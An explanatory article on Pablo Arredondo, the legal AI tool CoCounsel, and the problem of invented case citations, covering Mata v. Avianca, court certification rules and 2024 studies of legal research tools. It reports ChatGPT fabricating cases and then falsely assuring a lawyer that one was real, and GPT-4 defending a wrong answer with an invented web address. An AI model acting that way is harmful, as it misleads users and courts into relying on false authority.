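# Pablo Arredondo on invented case citations, Mata v. Avianca and the lawyer's duty to verify

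## Before Mata: how Arredondo met invented cases and designed around them, 2022 to early 2023

Pablo Arredondo is an American lawyer and legal technologist who cofounded the research company Casetext and helped build CoCounsel, an early legal assistant that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. His work bears on a problem courts have faced since 2023, when lawyers began filing papers that cite decisions that do not exist. The citations come from large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to write answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. False output that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers over a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented.

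Arredondo considers general-purpose chatbots unfit for legal research and tools tied to real case law much safer. He thinks lawyers' existing duties require them to check what they file. His distrust of chatbots began before *Mata*, when one misled him about his own work.

### From keywords to GPT-4

Arredondo graduated from Stanford Law School in 2005 and became a patent litigator at the firm Kirkland & Ellis. Litigators rely on precedent, and the databases he used searched for literal words. In a podcast interview recorded in early 2024, Cognitive Revolution's *AI and the Practice of Law*, he said that a keyword search returns useless decisions that happen to contain the word and misses important ones that use other language. A lawyer can discard the useless results but has no way to notice a case that never appeared.

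After leaving practice, he cofounded a start-up, Occam Law, to build a different search engine. He then joined Jake Heller, another Stanford-trained lawyer, who had launched Casetext in October 2013. Heller originally planned a free, crowdsourced Wikipedia for law, but lawyers who bill by the hour had little time to write for it, as he recalled in Stanford Law School's *A Discussion with Casetext Co-Founders Jake Heller, JD ’10, and Pablo Arredondo*. The company turned to one of Arredondo's older ideas, software that analyzes the citations in a brief and suggests relevant decisions missing from it. The software relied on indirect patterns, much as a music service recommends a song because people who listen to it also tend to play another.

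Casetext began using language models around 2018 for a narrower task. It needed a citator, a service that shows how later courts have treated a decision, including whether they overruled it. A computer can easily find "we overrule *Jenkins*", but it has more trouble when a judge, in Arredondo's made-up example, consigns *Jenkins* to the dustbin of oblivion. Casetext applied the method behind BERT, an early language model whose code Google had published, to American case law. The resulting model flagged overrulings in wording nobody had thought to list, and human reviewers checked the flags. Casetext used the same method to build Parallel Search, which accepted a whole sentence and returned decisions close to it in meaning. A test sentence about an employee fired for not wearing a mask brought up cases about workers without safety helmets.

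GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, impressed Arredondo, but he almost immediately thought it too unreliable for lawyers. On September 16, 2022, OpenAI showed him and Heller GPT-4 under a confidentiality agreement. He said they shifted the whole company's focus to it within 12 hours, though later in the same interview he said 48.

OpenAI gave the company access through a channel in the messaging program Slack, and Arredondo asked GPT-4 about a case he had litigated. The answer was wrong, but so believable that he began to doubt his own memory. When he objected, the model replied that he could brag about the cases he had worked on if he liked, but it was right, and it gave a web address as proof. The address was also invented and led nowhere. This is a single anecdote, but he did not shape it afterwards to fit *Mata*, since Above the Law (2023), a legal news site, reported the same story in March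 2023, without naming the model.

### Why a model invents a citation

A legal citation is easy to imitate because it has a fixed form: two parties, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model learns that form from many examples, whether or not it has retained the particular case a user wants. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, illustrates prediction with a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that stops before the year. The preceding words are enough for a model to predict "1776". When the preceding words are not enough, the model still produces a continuation that is just as fluent.

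A language model can invent facts even if its training text contains no errors, though errors make the problem worse. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered a model that learns only from true statements. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no rule, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not seen. They also assumed that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Training a model to predict text pushes it toward calibration. The share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be one the model has not seen. A calibrated model gives about that much probability to unseen statements, and nearly all of it goes to false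 ones because the model cannot tell which are true.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument by comparing two tasks: producing a valid statement, and merely sorting given statements into valid and erroneous. They proved that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_sort is the rate at which its own probabilities missort an even mix of valid and erroneous statements, V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays the middle term is tiny, since every correct date has 364 wrong ones beside it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect the model, before any further tuning, to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

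It is less clear whether court decisions are like birthdays. Kalai and Vempala thought that published books and articles were not, because catalogs, CVs and other works mention them repeatedly. They saw no statistical reason why a model would have to invent such references, and suspected that limited model capacity was the cause. A leading Supreme Court precedent is surely like a well-known book in this respect, but a trial-court order that nobody has cited is probably closer to a birthday.

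Further tuning should teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a mistake or "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent benchmarks grade answers strictly as right or wrong. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1−t) points for each error. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a model that is less than 90% likely to be right scores better on average by saying "I don't know".

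Invented citations are seldom made up from nothing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared academic references that had failed verification with the nearest real publications. Of these references, 58.3 percent were so close to a real publication that they were probably genuine and had narrowly failed the matching test. About three quarters of the rest were corrupted versions of real titles, and only about one in seven resembled no real publication. If the same is true of legal citations, a typical fake case consists largely of real parts, which would explain how one could get past a specialist. Stronger models fabricate fewer citations but still fabricate some. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier count in which 55 percent of the academic citations from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, were entirely fabricated, compared with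 18 percent from GPT-4.

### Search first, then write

Arredondo concluded that GPT-4 was unusable as a legal chatbot because it hallucinated and its knowledge was out of date. Casetext built CoCounsel around retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and the model answers from what the search found. Casetext's 2023 article *AI and machine learning experts, experienced attorneys* compared GPT-4 to a brain and the company's database of cases, statutes and regulations to a memory.

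Before anyone asks a question, the system splits long documents into passages, or "chunks", because a model can take in only so much text at a time and becomes less accurate as the amount grows. Arredondo compared the larger capacities on offer to a boat that seats 100 people but sinks with more than ten aboard. Deciding where to split a document takes some legal judgment, since a question in a deposition transcript is of little use without its answer. Search software then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. For case law, Casetext used its own embedding model, trained on American decisions, which in late 2022 and early 2023 gave more accurate results than the alternatives it tried. Casetext left GPT-4 almost entirely as OpenAI had made it.

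When a lawyer types a question, the system breaks it into several research queries, runs them against the database and gives the best passages to GPT-4. The model is instructed to base its answer on those passages or give none. Arredondo called doing otherwise "freestyling an answer".

Kalai and Vempala note that models add facts missing from a source even when told to use nothing else. They also say these errors are easier to deal with than errors about birthdays, because one can compare the output with the source and throw out what does not match. CoCounsel did this for quotations, using conventional software to look up each quoted passage in the cited decision. The software compared text without making predictions, so a quotation could not pass just by sounding plausible. The system also linked each case it cited to the decision in the database.

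Later evidence suggests that such routine checks matter a great deal. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested ten commercial systems with web search. They found that between 3 and 13 percent of the web addresses the systems cited had no record in the Internet's main archive and had probably never existed. Systems with web search were therefore still producing dead links like Arredondo's. When the researchers gave three models a small program that tests whether an address works, the share of broken addresses fell below 1 percent.

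A link shows that a case exists, and a matching quotation shows that the court wrote those words, but neither shows that the decision supports the lawyer's argument. Arredondo made roughly this distinction himself. He said of a linked case, "It can't not be a real case," but conceded that the system sometimes misread a judge or misunderstood what the user wanted. His employer was less careful, claiming in the Casetext article that the design left "no opportunity for CoCounsel to hallucinate". Arredondo later described the aim as at most a "de minimis" amount of hallucination, which is easier to defend but is not a measurement either. Independent measurements of legal research tools came only in 2024.

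That left the lawyer as the last check, and the links were meant to make checking quick. Arredondo described the approach to Above the Law as "Trust but verify." Casetext chose not to market CoCounsel to people representing themselves for the same reason. He explained that the memos looked finished, and that it takes a lawyer to see that one has left out an exception.

### Trying to make it fail

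Casetext set up "trust teams" of engineers and practicing lawyers whose job, as Arredondo described it, was to try to catch the system messing up. They looked for wrong answers, misquoted cases and outright inventions. By the company's count, the teams spent more than 4,000 hours on about 30,000 legal questions between October 2022 and March 2023, mostly rewriting the instructions to GPT-4 and comparing results. More than 400 outside lawyers also used trial versions. These figures measure effort and do not include the error rate a cautious buyer would have wanted.

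The launch is better evidence that the testing affected what the company released. Arredondo recalled 16 or more features in the trial version, and he told The Geek in Review, a legal technology podcast, that the company kept only those that had "passed muster". LawNext (2023), a legal technology news site, listed seven when CoCounsel came out on March 1, 2023. The company dropped a popular tool for building timelines, even though users protested. Users could still open a free-form chat, but only after switching off a setting named "Safety Mode".

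Early outside trials were small. Bob Ambrogi of LawNext uploaded a set of Massachusetts bills and asked three questions about them. CoCounsel handled two well. The third asked whether any bill would affect the newspaper business, and CoCounsel could not determine an answer even for bills that clearly would. This was the right way to fail for a product designed to give no answer when unsure, though it was not very useful. Nick Hafen, who ran legal technology education at Brigham Young University's law library, told the ABA Journal that a research memo on federal debt-collection law was accurate and that its cases "were all real", though he found other tasks the tool was not ready for.

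Publicity that spring centered on GPT-4's bar exam results. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), which Arredondo coauthored, reported a Uniform Bar Exam score above every US passing threshold. OpenAI had advertised a 90th-percentile score, but *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) put the model below the 69th percentile of July test-takers.

In Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, an interview from April 2023, Arredondo called GPT-4 the first model "smart enough" to power professional products, but said it was not sufficient on its own for professional use by lawyers. He said the technology "still requires attorney oversight" and was "not a robot lawyer". He later warned that the output can seem so good that lawyers stop checking it.

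## Mata v. Avianca in 2023 and the case for relying on existing duties

On March 1, 2023, the day CoCounsel came out, New York lawyer Peter LoDuca filed the court paper that made invented citations famous. His client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Judge P. Kevin Castel described what happened next in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of June 22, 2023.

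### How the invented cases reached the court

Avianca had asked the court in January to dismiss the suit as too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives an injured passenger two years to sue. A US bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor, and Mata's lawyers argued that an airline's bankruptcy also pauses the treaty's time limit.

LoDuca's colleague Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the filing. He had started the case in state court, where he had always practiced, and kept working on it after Avianca moved it to a federal court in which he could not appear. Their firm, Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the leading legal databases. It subscribed to Fastcase, another legal database, but with only limited access to federal cases. When Schwartz could not find what he needed there, he tried ChatGPT,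 which he had never used and took for "a super search engine".

He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit, and it answered in general terms without citing a case. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

LoDuca read the result for style and grammar and signed it under penalty of perjury without looking at any of the cases. On March 15, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. LoDuca passed their brief to Schwartz unread, and neither man withdrew anything. Castel searched for the cases himself without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce nine decisions. LoDuca got a week's extension by saying he was on vacation, though Schwartz was the one away. On April 25 he filed an affidavit, again written by Schwartz,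 with copies or excerpts of all but one of the decisions, six of which ChatGPT had invented.

The most elaborate fake was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court. It began as a claim over the death of George Varghese, turned into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight from Bangkok, and stopped without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". But like the corrupted academic references described earlier, it drew heavily on real material. The three judges named on its panel exist, and its docket number and page reference belong to other cases. It cited *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a real Supreme Court decision of 1996, but gave the wrong court, page and year. It cited several other decisions correctly but attributed to them words or holdings they do not contain, so a lawyer who only confirmed that those decisions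 exist would have missed the problem.

Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He testified that he supposed it might be unpublished or hard to get, and "just never thought it could be made up." He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the answer that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He gave conflicting accounts of when and why he asked.

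On May 4, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, and on May 25 Schwartz finally admitted where the cases had come from. After a hearing on June 8, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made them send his opinion to Mata and to each judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. According to Above the Law, he dismissed Mata's suit but did not refer the lawyers for discipline.

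### Failing to check and standing by the cases

Castel acted mainly under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. If the opposing side asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the paper, and after that a judge may punish conduct that was merely unreasonable. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, precedent in his circuit required him to find subjective bad faith, which includes deliberately avoiding a fact one has strong reason to suspect.

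Castel based one finding against LoDuca purely on his failure to check. LoDuca had read none of the cases and made no other inquiry before signing on March 1, though he knew that Schwartz had little experience of federal law and poor research tools. Castel held that making no inquiry was in itself bad faith, whereas an inadequate inquiry might be unreasonable without being in bad faith. LoDuca broke the rule again when he swore to the April affidavit after only reading it over, and Castel treated his lie about the vacation as further evidence of bad faith.

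The finding against Schwartz depended on what he did after Avianca questioned the cases. Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would merely have been unreasonable. But by April 25 Schwartz knew that neither Avianca nor the judge could find the cases. He had also failed to find *Varghese* himself, yet he helped submit it to the court without saying so. He later claimed that ChatGPT had only supplemented his research, although it had supplied all of his substantive arguments.

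Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" had the lawyers admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's March brief or his April orders. The firm never accepted the finding of bad faith and called the episode a "good faith mistake" in a statement quoted in Reuters' *New York lawyers sanctioned for using fake ChatGPT cases in legal brief* (2023). That fairly describes what Schwartz believed on March 1, if one accepts his testimony, but it does not explain the April affidavit.

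The judge did not punish anyone for using AI. He opened his opinion by noting that good lawyers properly get help from junior colleagues, encyclopedias and databases, and he saw "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance". He did not say which tools are reliable. He wrote that existing rules require lawyers to make sure their filings are accurate.

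### Arredondo's argument for the rules already in force

Arredondo does not appear to have commented on *Mata* by name. Speaking to Cognitive Revolution in early 2024, he mentioned "horror stories" about lawyers who had relied on the technology in court, and said he felt lucky that GPT-4 had fooled him in the lab first. He also remembered start-ups whose advertisements showed screenshots with nonexistent cases.

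By then Arredondo had advised courts and state bars that were considering new rules. He thought the existing rules, "if properly applied, get you 99% of the way there." He cited the duty of technological competence, which most states now have, and the duty of candor to the court. He added that nobody needed either duty to know that a lawyer should read a case before sending it to a judge. He was talking only about the regulation of lawyers, and he referred the interviewer to better-qualified people on copyright in training data.

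Of the duties he had in mind, Rule 11 applies most directly to an unread citation. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law and cannot support a serious argument for changing the law. The certification continues after filing, so a lawyer also violates the rule by continuing to rely on a case after learning that it is fake. Rule 11 is less useful when a lawyer misreads a real case, because a merely incorrect statement of law is not sanctionable.

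The duty of competence applies earlier, when the lawyer chooses a tool. A lawyer who mistakes a chatbot for a search engine, even honestly, lacks knowledge needed to use it. The duty therefore covers Schwartz's error even on his own account, although Castel did not rule on the point.

New York's duty of candor forbids a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of law to a court, or to leave one uncorrected. A lawyer who cites a fake case believing it is real has not knowingly made a false statement, but he must correct the record once he learns the truth. In *Mata*, the duty applies mostly to the lawyers' conduct in the weeks after March 15. Castel quoted New York's rule but based the penalty on Rule 11 and, alternatively, on the court's inherent power.

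LoDuca's part in the case raises the question of supervision, since he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years and signed his work. The lawyers compared him to an associate whom another judge had declined to sanction for repeating a client's false statement. Castel rejected the comparison because that associate had no reason to suspect anything. The Texas Lawbook, a legal news publication, carried an argument that the duty to supervise also covers AI. Texas conduct rules already require lawyers to review work that others create, and text from a model can be treated in the same way. Rule 11 also gives firms a reason to supervise, because it normally makes them share responsibility for their lawyers' violations, as it did in Mata.

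*Mata* supports Arredondo's view that existing duties cover invented citations, since Castel needed no new rule to sanction both lawyers and the firm. But these duties were all in force on March 1, 2023, and LoDuca still did not open a single case. Arredondo's 99 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the condition "if properly applied".

### How much checking he asks for

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, bought Casetext in August 2023. In Stanford Law School's *A Discussion with Casetext Co-Founders*, an interview published after the sale, a law professor asked what guardrails legal AI needed. Arredondo again pointed to existing duties, including "checking the work of something if you're not sure about it", and wanted the profession to apply them "aggressively and with some common sense".

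Taken literally, that is a weak standard, because it has lawyers check a case only when they doubt it, and invented cases often raise no doubt. Schwartz said he could not imagine that ChatGPT would make up a case. Arredondo himself had briefly trusted GPT-4 over his memory of a lawsuit he had worked on.

But that was a passing phrase in a spoken list, and in the podcast he set a stricter standard: a lawyer must read every case before sending it to a judge, however sure the lawyer feels. The two remarks are compatible if they concern different kinds of work. Arredondo told Cognitive Revolution about experiments in which GPT-4 sorted some three million documents by relevance. A lawyer who had to reread all of them would gain nothing from the tool, so the lawyer must judge which ones to check. A brief cites perhaps a few dozen cases, and a lawyer can read them all. Arredondo did not make this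 distinction himself, but it makes the best sense of what he said.

His cofounder Jake Heller put the duty more firmly in the same Stanford interview, saying that lawyers must make sure they are confident that the results are sound. Heller's wording requires lawyers to establish that confidence, while Arredondo's lets a lawyer who already feels confident stop checking.

Their employer's official position is broader than either of theirs. Thomson Reuters (2025) stated that each of its products carries guidance that a human should verify all AI-generated results. Emily Colbert (2026), the head of its CoCounsel litigation business, wrote in *If You Can’t Verify It, You Can’t Sign It* that to verify an output, a lawyer should be able to trace it to its source, check that the source is still good law, and inspect the reasoning that connects them. These checks would catch the real decisions misused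 in *Varghese*, which a search for the case names would miss, but they also take up some of the time that the product is meant to save.

### The case for a certificate

Some judges added new requirements rather than wait for the existing rules to work. On May 30, 2023, nine days before the hearing in *Mata*, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued what Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023) identifies as the first standing order on AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reprints it. Every lawyer before Starr had to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked whatever it drafted. He would strike filings from lawyers who did not file the certificate. His reasons were that the systems invent quotations and citations and that, unlike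 lawyers, they have sworn no oath and owe no loyalty to a client or to the truth.

Starr's order also required lawyers to check using "print reporters or traditional legal databases", while Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry and names no method. The difference matters because Schwartz did check, in a sense, by asking ChatGPT whether a case it had given him was real.

A certificate might also make it easier to sanction lawyers who don't check their citations. Castel observed that courts in his circuit have mostly found bad faith in false statements of fact, and less often in bad legal arguments. "A human checked these citations" is a statement of fact, so a judge could sanction a lawyer who signed it untruthfully without having to decide how poor an inquiry must be before it amounts to bad faith.

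But *Mata* also contains the best evidence against certificates. LoDuca had not read the cases cited in the March 1 filing, yet he declared under penalty of perjury that it was true and correct. He might well have signed a certificate too.

In November 2023 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule requiring anyone who used generative AI on a filing to certify that a human had reviewed all generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis". The comments it published show little agreement (Fifth Circuit, 2024). Brian King, a New Orleans lawyer, thought the rule unnecessary because a lazy lawyer could always have copied an unrelated brief from the internet. Alan Goldstein, a California lawyer, objected that the rule did not require the human reviewer to be a lawyer.

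Gary Sasso, president of the firm Carlton Fields, thought the proposal "almost worse than no policy at all". He wrote that it would let a lawyer have ChatGPT write a brief and a first-year associate confirm that the cases exist and that the brief describes them accurately. Nobody would have looked for adverse decisions or a better theory of the case. His objection also applies to Arredondo's position, because reading every case in a brief does not reveal the cases it omits. Sasso also objected to tools restricted to Westlaw's database, arguing that a model cannot understand what it reads there.

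Federal judge Xavier Rodriguez and legal scholar Maura Grossman suggested a simpler rule that would not mention AI. It would require everyone to certify the accuracy of all citations and legal analysis. This would cover copied briefs as well as those written by a chatbot, and nobody would have to decide whether a spelling checker or a search engine counts as generative AI.

In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed AI rule. Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won’t Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024) reported that many attorneys had considered existing rules enough. In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers that they must already check their filings and warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense." Grossman and the retired judge Paul Grimm welcomed the decision in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision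 Deters More AI Rules*. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew his own AI order after almost a year because he had come to find it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Other critics feared that such orders would discourage the use of helpful tools and create more obstacles for people without lawyers.

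Lawyers have continued to file invented citations under both approaches. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reported in 2025 that dozens of federal judges had AI orders and that lawyers were still citing fictional cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, decided in February 2026, the Fifth Circuit's chief judge, Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), recalled that her court had considered existing rules sufficient to deter misconduct and called invented citations "a problem that is getting worse—not better". Neither source compares courts that require certificates with courts that do not, so these sources don't show which policy works better.

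### Where the rules stood in late 2026

During 2026 several courts moved toward explicit requirements, though not all of them require lawyers to disclose AI use. Florida's Supreme Court adopted rules requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that what they cite exists and is accurate (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). This is close to what Rodriguez and Grossman had suggested. The superior court of Cherokee County, Georgia, required disclosure instead, and WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers* (2026) connects its order with AI-drafted motions in a murder case. Connecticut's state judges told filers to verify AI-produced citations and evidence independently, and Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that violators could lose their case.

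New York, where *Mata* began, has stayed closer to Arredondo's view. Its courts issued a guide in October 2026 that does not require lawyers to disclose AI use but does require them to verify every citation, including those they don't doubt, and document the check, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, pair verification with diligence, a long-standing professional duty.

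Rules that cover people without lawyers fill a gap in Arredondo's argument. Competence, candor and supervision are professional duties, so they don't bind people who represent themselves. Of the rules discussed here, only Rule 11 already binds those people in federal court, and they may not know about it.

The largest change came from the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver. In September 2026 it proposed that lawyers and self-represented parties who use AI certify that a human has checked that every cited source exists, the quotations are correct and the legal analysis is sound. Possible penalties ranged from fines to dismissal of the appeal. No other federal appeals court had such a rule, and the proposal could take effect on January 1, 2027, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters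 report. By late November the court had adopted a rule requiring human review of all filings that use AI, according to Henderson's *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026).

The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings for accuracy, but that the court kept seeing AI-generated material that nobody had properly checked. He and Arredondo agree about lawyers' duties to the court but differ on whether a reminder when lawyers file is worth the extra paperwork.

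## 2024: does a tool tied to real case law solve the problem?

How much a lawyer must check depends partly on how often the tool is wrong, and in 2023 nobody had measured that systematically for legal questions. Researchers at Stanford and Yale made the first large attempt in January 2024, when they tested general chatbots. Four months later, several of the same researchers published tests of products built for legal research, the kind Arredondo had helped create.

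### What the chatbots got wrong

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, randomly selected 5,000 decisions from each level of the federal courts and put 14 kinds of question about them to language models that had no database to consult. The easy questions asked for the court that decided a case or for its citation. Harder ones asked for a quotation, the year a later court overruled the decision, or its central holding, meaning the legal rule it stands for. For nine of the tasks, the researchers checked the answers against existing records. They had no answer key for the other five, so they asked each question twice and counted contradictory answers as a hallucination. This method misses cases where a model makes the same mistake both times, so the true hallucination rates on those tasks may be higher.

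The January version covered GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, for which Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) reported hallucination rates of 69 to 88 percent. An April version added GPT-4, which had the lowest rate, 58 percent.

The 58 percent figure measures how often GPT-4 got a fact wrong about real decisions, most of them presumably obscure because the sample was random. It is not the share of cases GPT-4 cites that are fake. The error rate also depended on how the researchers asked. When they requested a quotation from a Supreme Court case, GPT-4 gave a false one 31 percent of the time. The rate rose to 85 percent when they put three sample answers before the request, perhaps because the samples made the model less likely to decline.

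The models seemed good at confirming that real cases existed, but this was partly because they tended to answer yes about any case. That helps explain *Mata*, in which ChatGPT answered yes when Schwartz asked whether *Varghese* was real. The models made the fewest errors about Supreme Court decisions and the most about trial-court decisions. They were also poor at telling whether a decision was still valid. When GPT-4 was given Supreme Court cases that had never been overruled and asked what year they were overruled, it gave a year 53 percent of the time.

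### Two claims in Arredondo's reply

Arredondo answered the January version in the October/November 2024 ABA Journal article *Will generative AI ever fix its hallucination problem?* He objected that a study of chatbots doesn't show what retrieval adds. "CoCounsel is emphatically not such a chatbot," he said, because it connects the model to an up-to-date source, and this "substantially reduces hallucinations." He added that "AI is not infallible, even when not hallucinating."

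He was right that the study by Dahl and colleagues had tested only off-the-shelf models. They expected that models with legal databases would soon "solve or at least mask" errors on the simpler questions. Whether such a database solves the errors or only masks them depends on which of two claims one means.

Earlier that year, Arredondo had guaranteed that a case with a link must be a real case. The tool's design makes this nearly true, but the guarantee does not cover statements without a link.

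The weaker claim is that the answer is usually right. Supporting it requires a count of right and wrong answers, while the strong claim can be defended by explaining how the software works. The host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast asked Arredondo whether he tracked a measure of reliability and could promise users that they would never have an embarrassing moment. Arredondo replied that nobody could promise that about a human employee either. He described constant testing and a weekly meeting about complaints, but he gave no error rate.

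### The first test of legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) made such a count for three grounded legal tools, which search a maintained collection of legal material and link their answers to it. The tools were Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4 without a database.

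The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not favor the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy concerned a particular court or a recent change in the law, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption. People with legal training graded every answer by hand. When another grader independently marked a sample of 48, the grades matched 85 percent of the time.

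An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or if it cited a source that did not support it. It counted as accurate if it was correct and had valid citations, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without sources. The results, from March to May 2024, were:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
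| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three, which puts its rate above a third. The test supports Arredondo to that extent. But the three tools improved on GPT-4 partly by not answering. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated about 21 percent of the time, Westlaw 44 percent and Ask Practical Law AI 46 percent. Magesh and colleagues concluded that when the two Thomson Reuters products responded, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Declining to answer is still better than inventing something, and Casetext had designed CoCounsel to decline, but a lawyer who gets an answer needs to know how far to trust it.

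The percentages have limits. A single false statement made a whole answer count as hallucinated, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for a false statement. The researchers chose hard questions to test the companies' claims that they had avoided or eliminated hallucinations, and did not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. The products were also changing quickly. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test.

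The individual mistakes are more informative than the totals because they match the two weaknesses Arredondo had named: misreading a judge and misunderstanding the user. Westlaw's tool reported that the court in a case about the online game Second Life had recognized players' full intellectual property rights, but the judge was only describing what the defendant company had announced. Ask Practical Law AI misunderstood a question about whether an airline could get a wrongful-death suit over a plane crash dismissed. The question was about negligence, but the tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

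Reasoning errors like the first contributed to 61 percent of Westlaw's hallucinated answers. Poor retrieval was the most common cause for Lexis+ AI, at 47 percent. A better database would not have prevented the Second Life mistake, because the tool found the right passage but misdescribed it.

Lexis+ AI also gave a wrong answer with a working link. When the researchers asked it for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision by a different judge. In Stanford Law School's *AI, Liability, and Hallucinations in a Changing Tech and Law Environment* (2025), Daniel Ho, who worked on both studies, said that some vendors' claims to be free of hallucinations concerned only whether the underlying case exists. The Wilgarten answer meets that standard because *Luther v. Locke* is a real case.

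### Thomson Reuters replies, and the question of CoCounsel

The first release of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Emily Colbert, then responsible for it, objected on the company's blog that the tool searches practice guides and was never meant for researching cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters had pointed the researchers to AI-Assisted Research shortly before publication, and she was confident that a follow-up would go well. Magesh and colleagues say the company had refused them access to that product three times. Once they could test it, it had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

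Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, then wrote that the company's own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy. Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a senior lawyer had settled disagreements. He suspected that the study used kinds of questions that Thomson Reuters customers rarely or never ask. That may explain part of the gap between 90 percent and the study's 42 percent, and differences in scoring may explain more. The study's figure excludes correct answers without sources, and the company said it also weighed how helpful an answer was and how much harm an error could do. The study sets out its questions and grading rules. When Thomson Reuters was asked whether it would publish its tests, it spoke of forming a consortium to develop shared ones.

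The company was also using a narrower definition of "hallucination." It told Artificial Lawyer, a legal technology news site, that it had traditionally used the word to mean a fabrication, and that it rarely saw one in the Westlaw tool (*Thomson Reuters*, 2024). Arredondo's phrase "even when not hallucinating" relies on a similar distinction. Under the study's definition, a system that misreads a judge is hallucinating. That August, Dahn largely gave up the narrow usage in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), preferring the word "errors" because customers worry at least as much about a real case that is wrong for the question as about an invented one.

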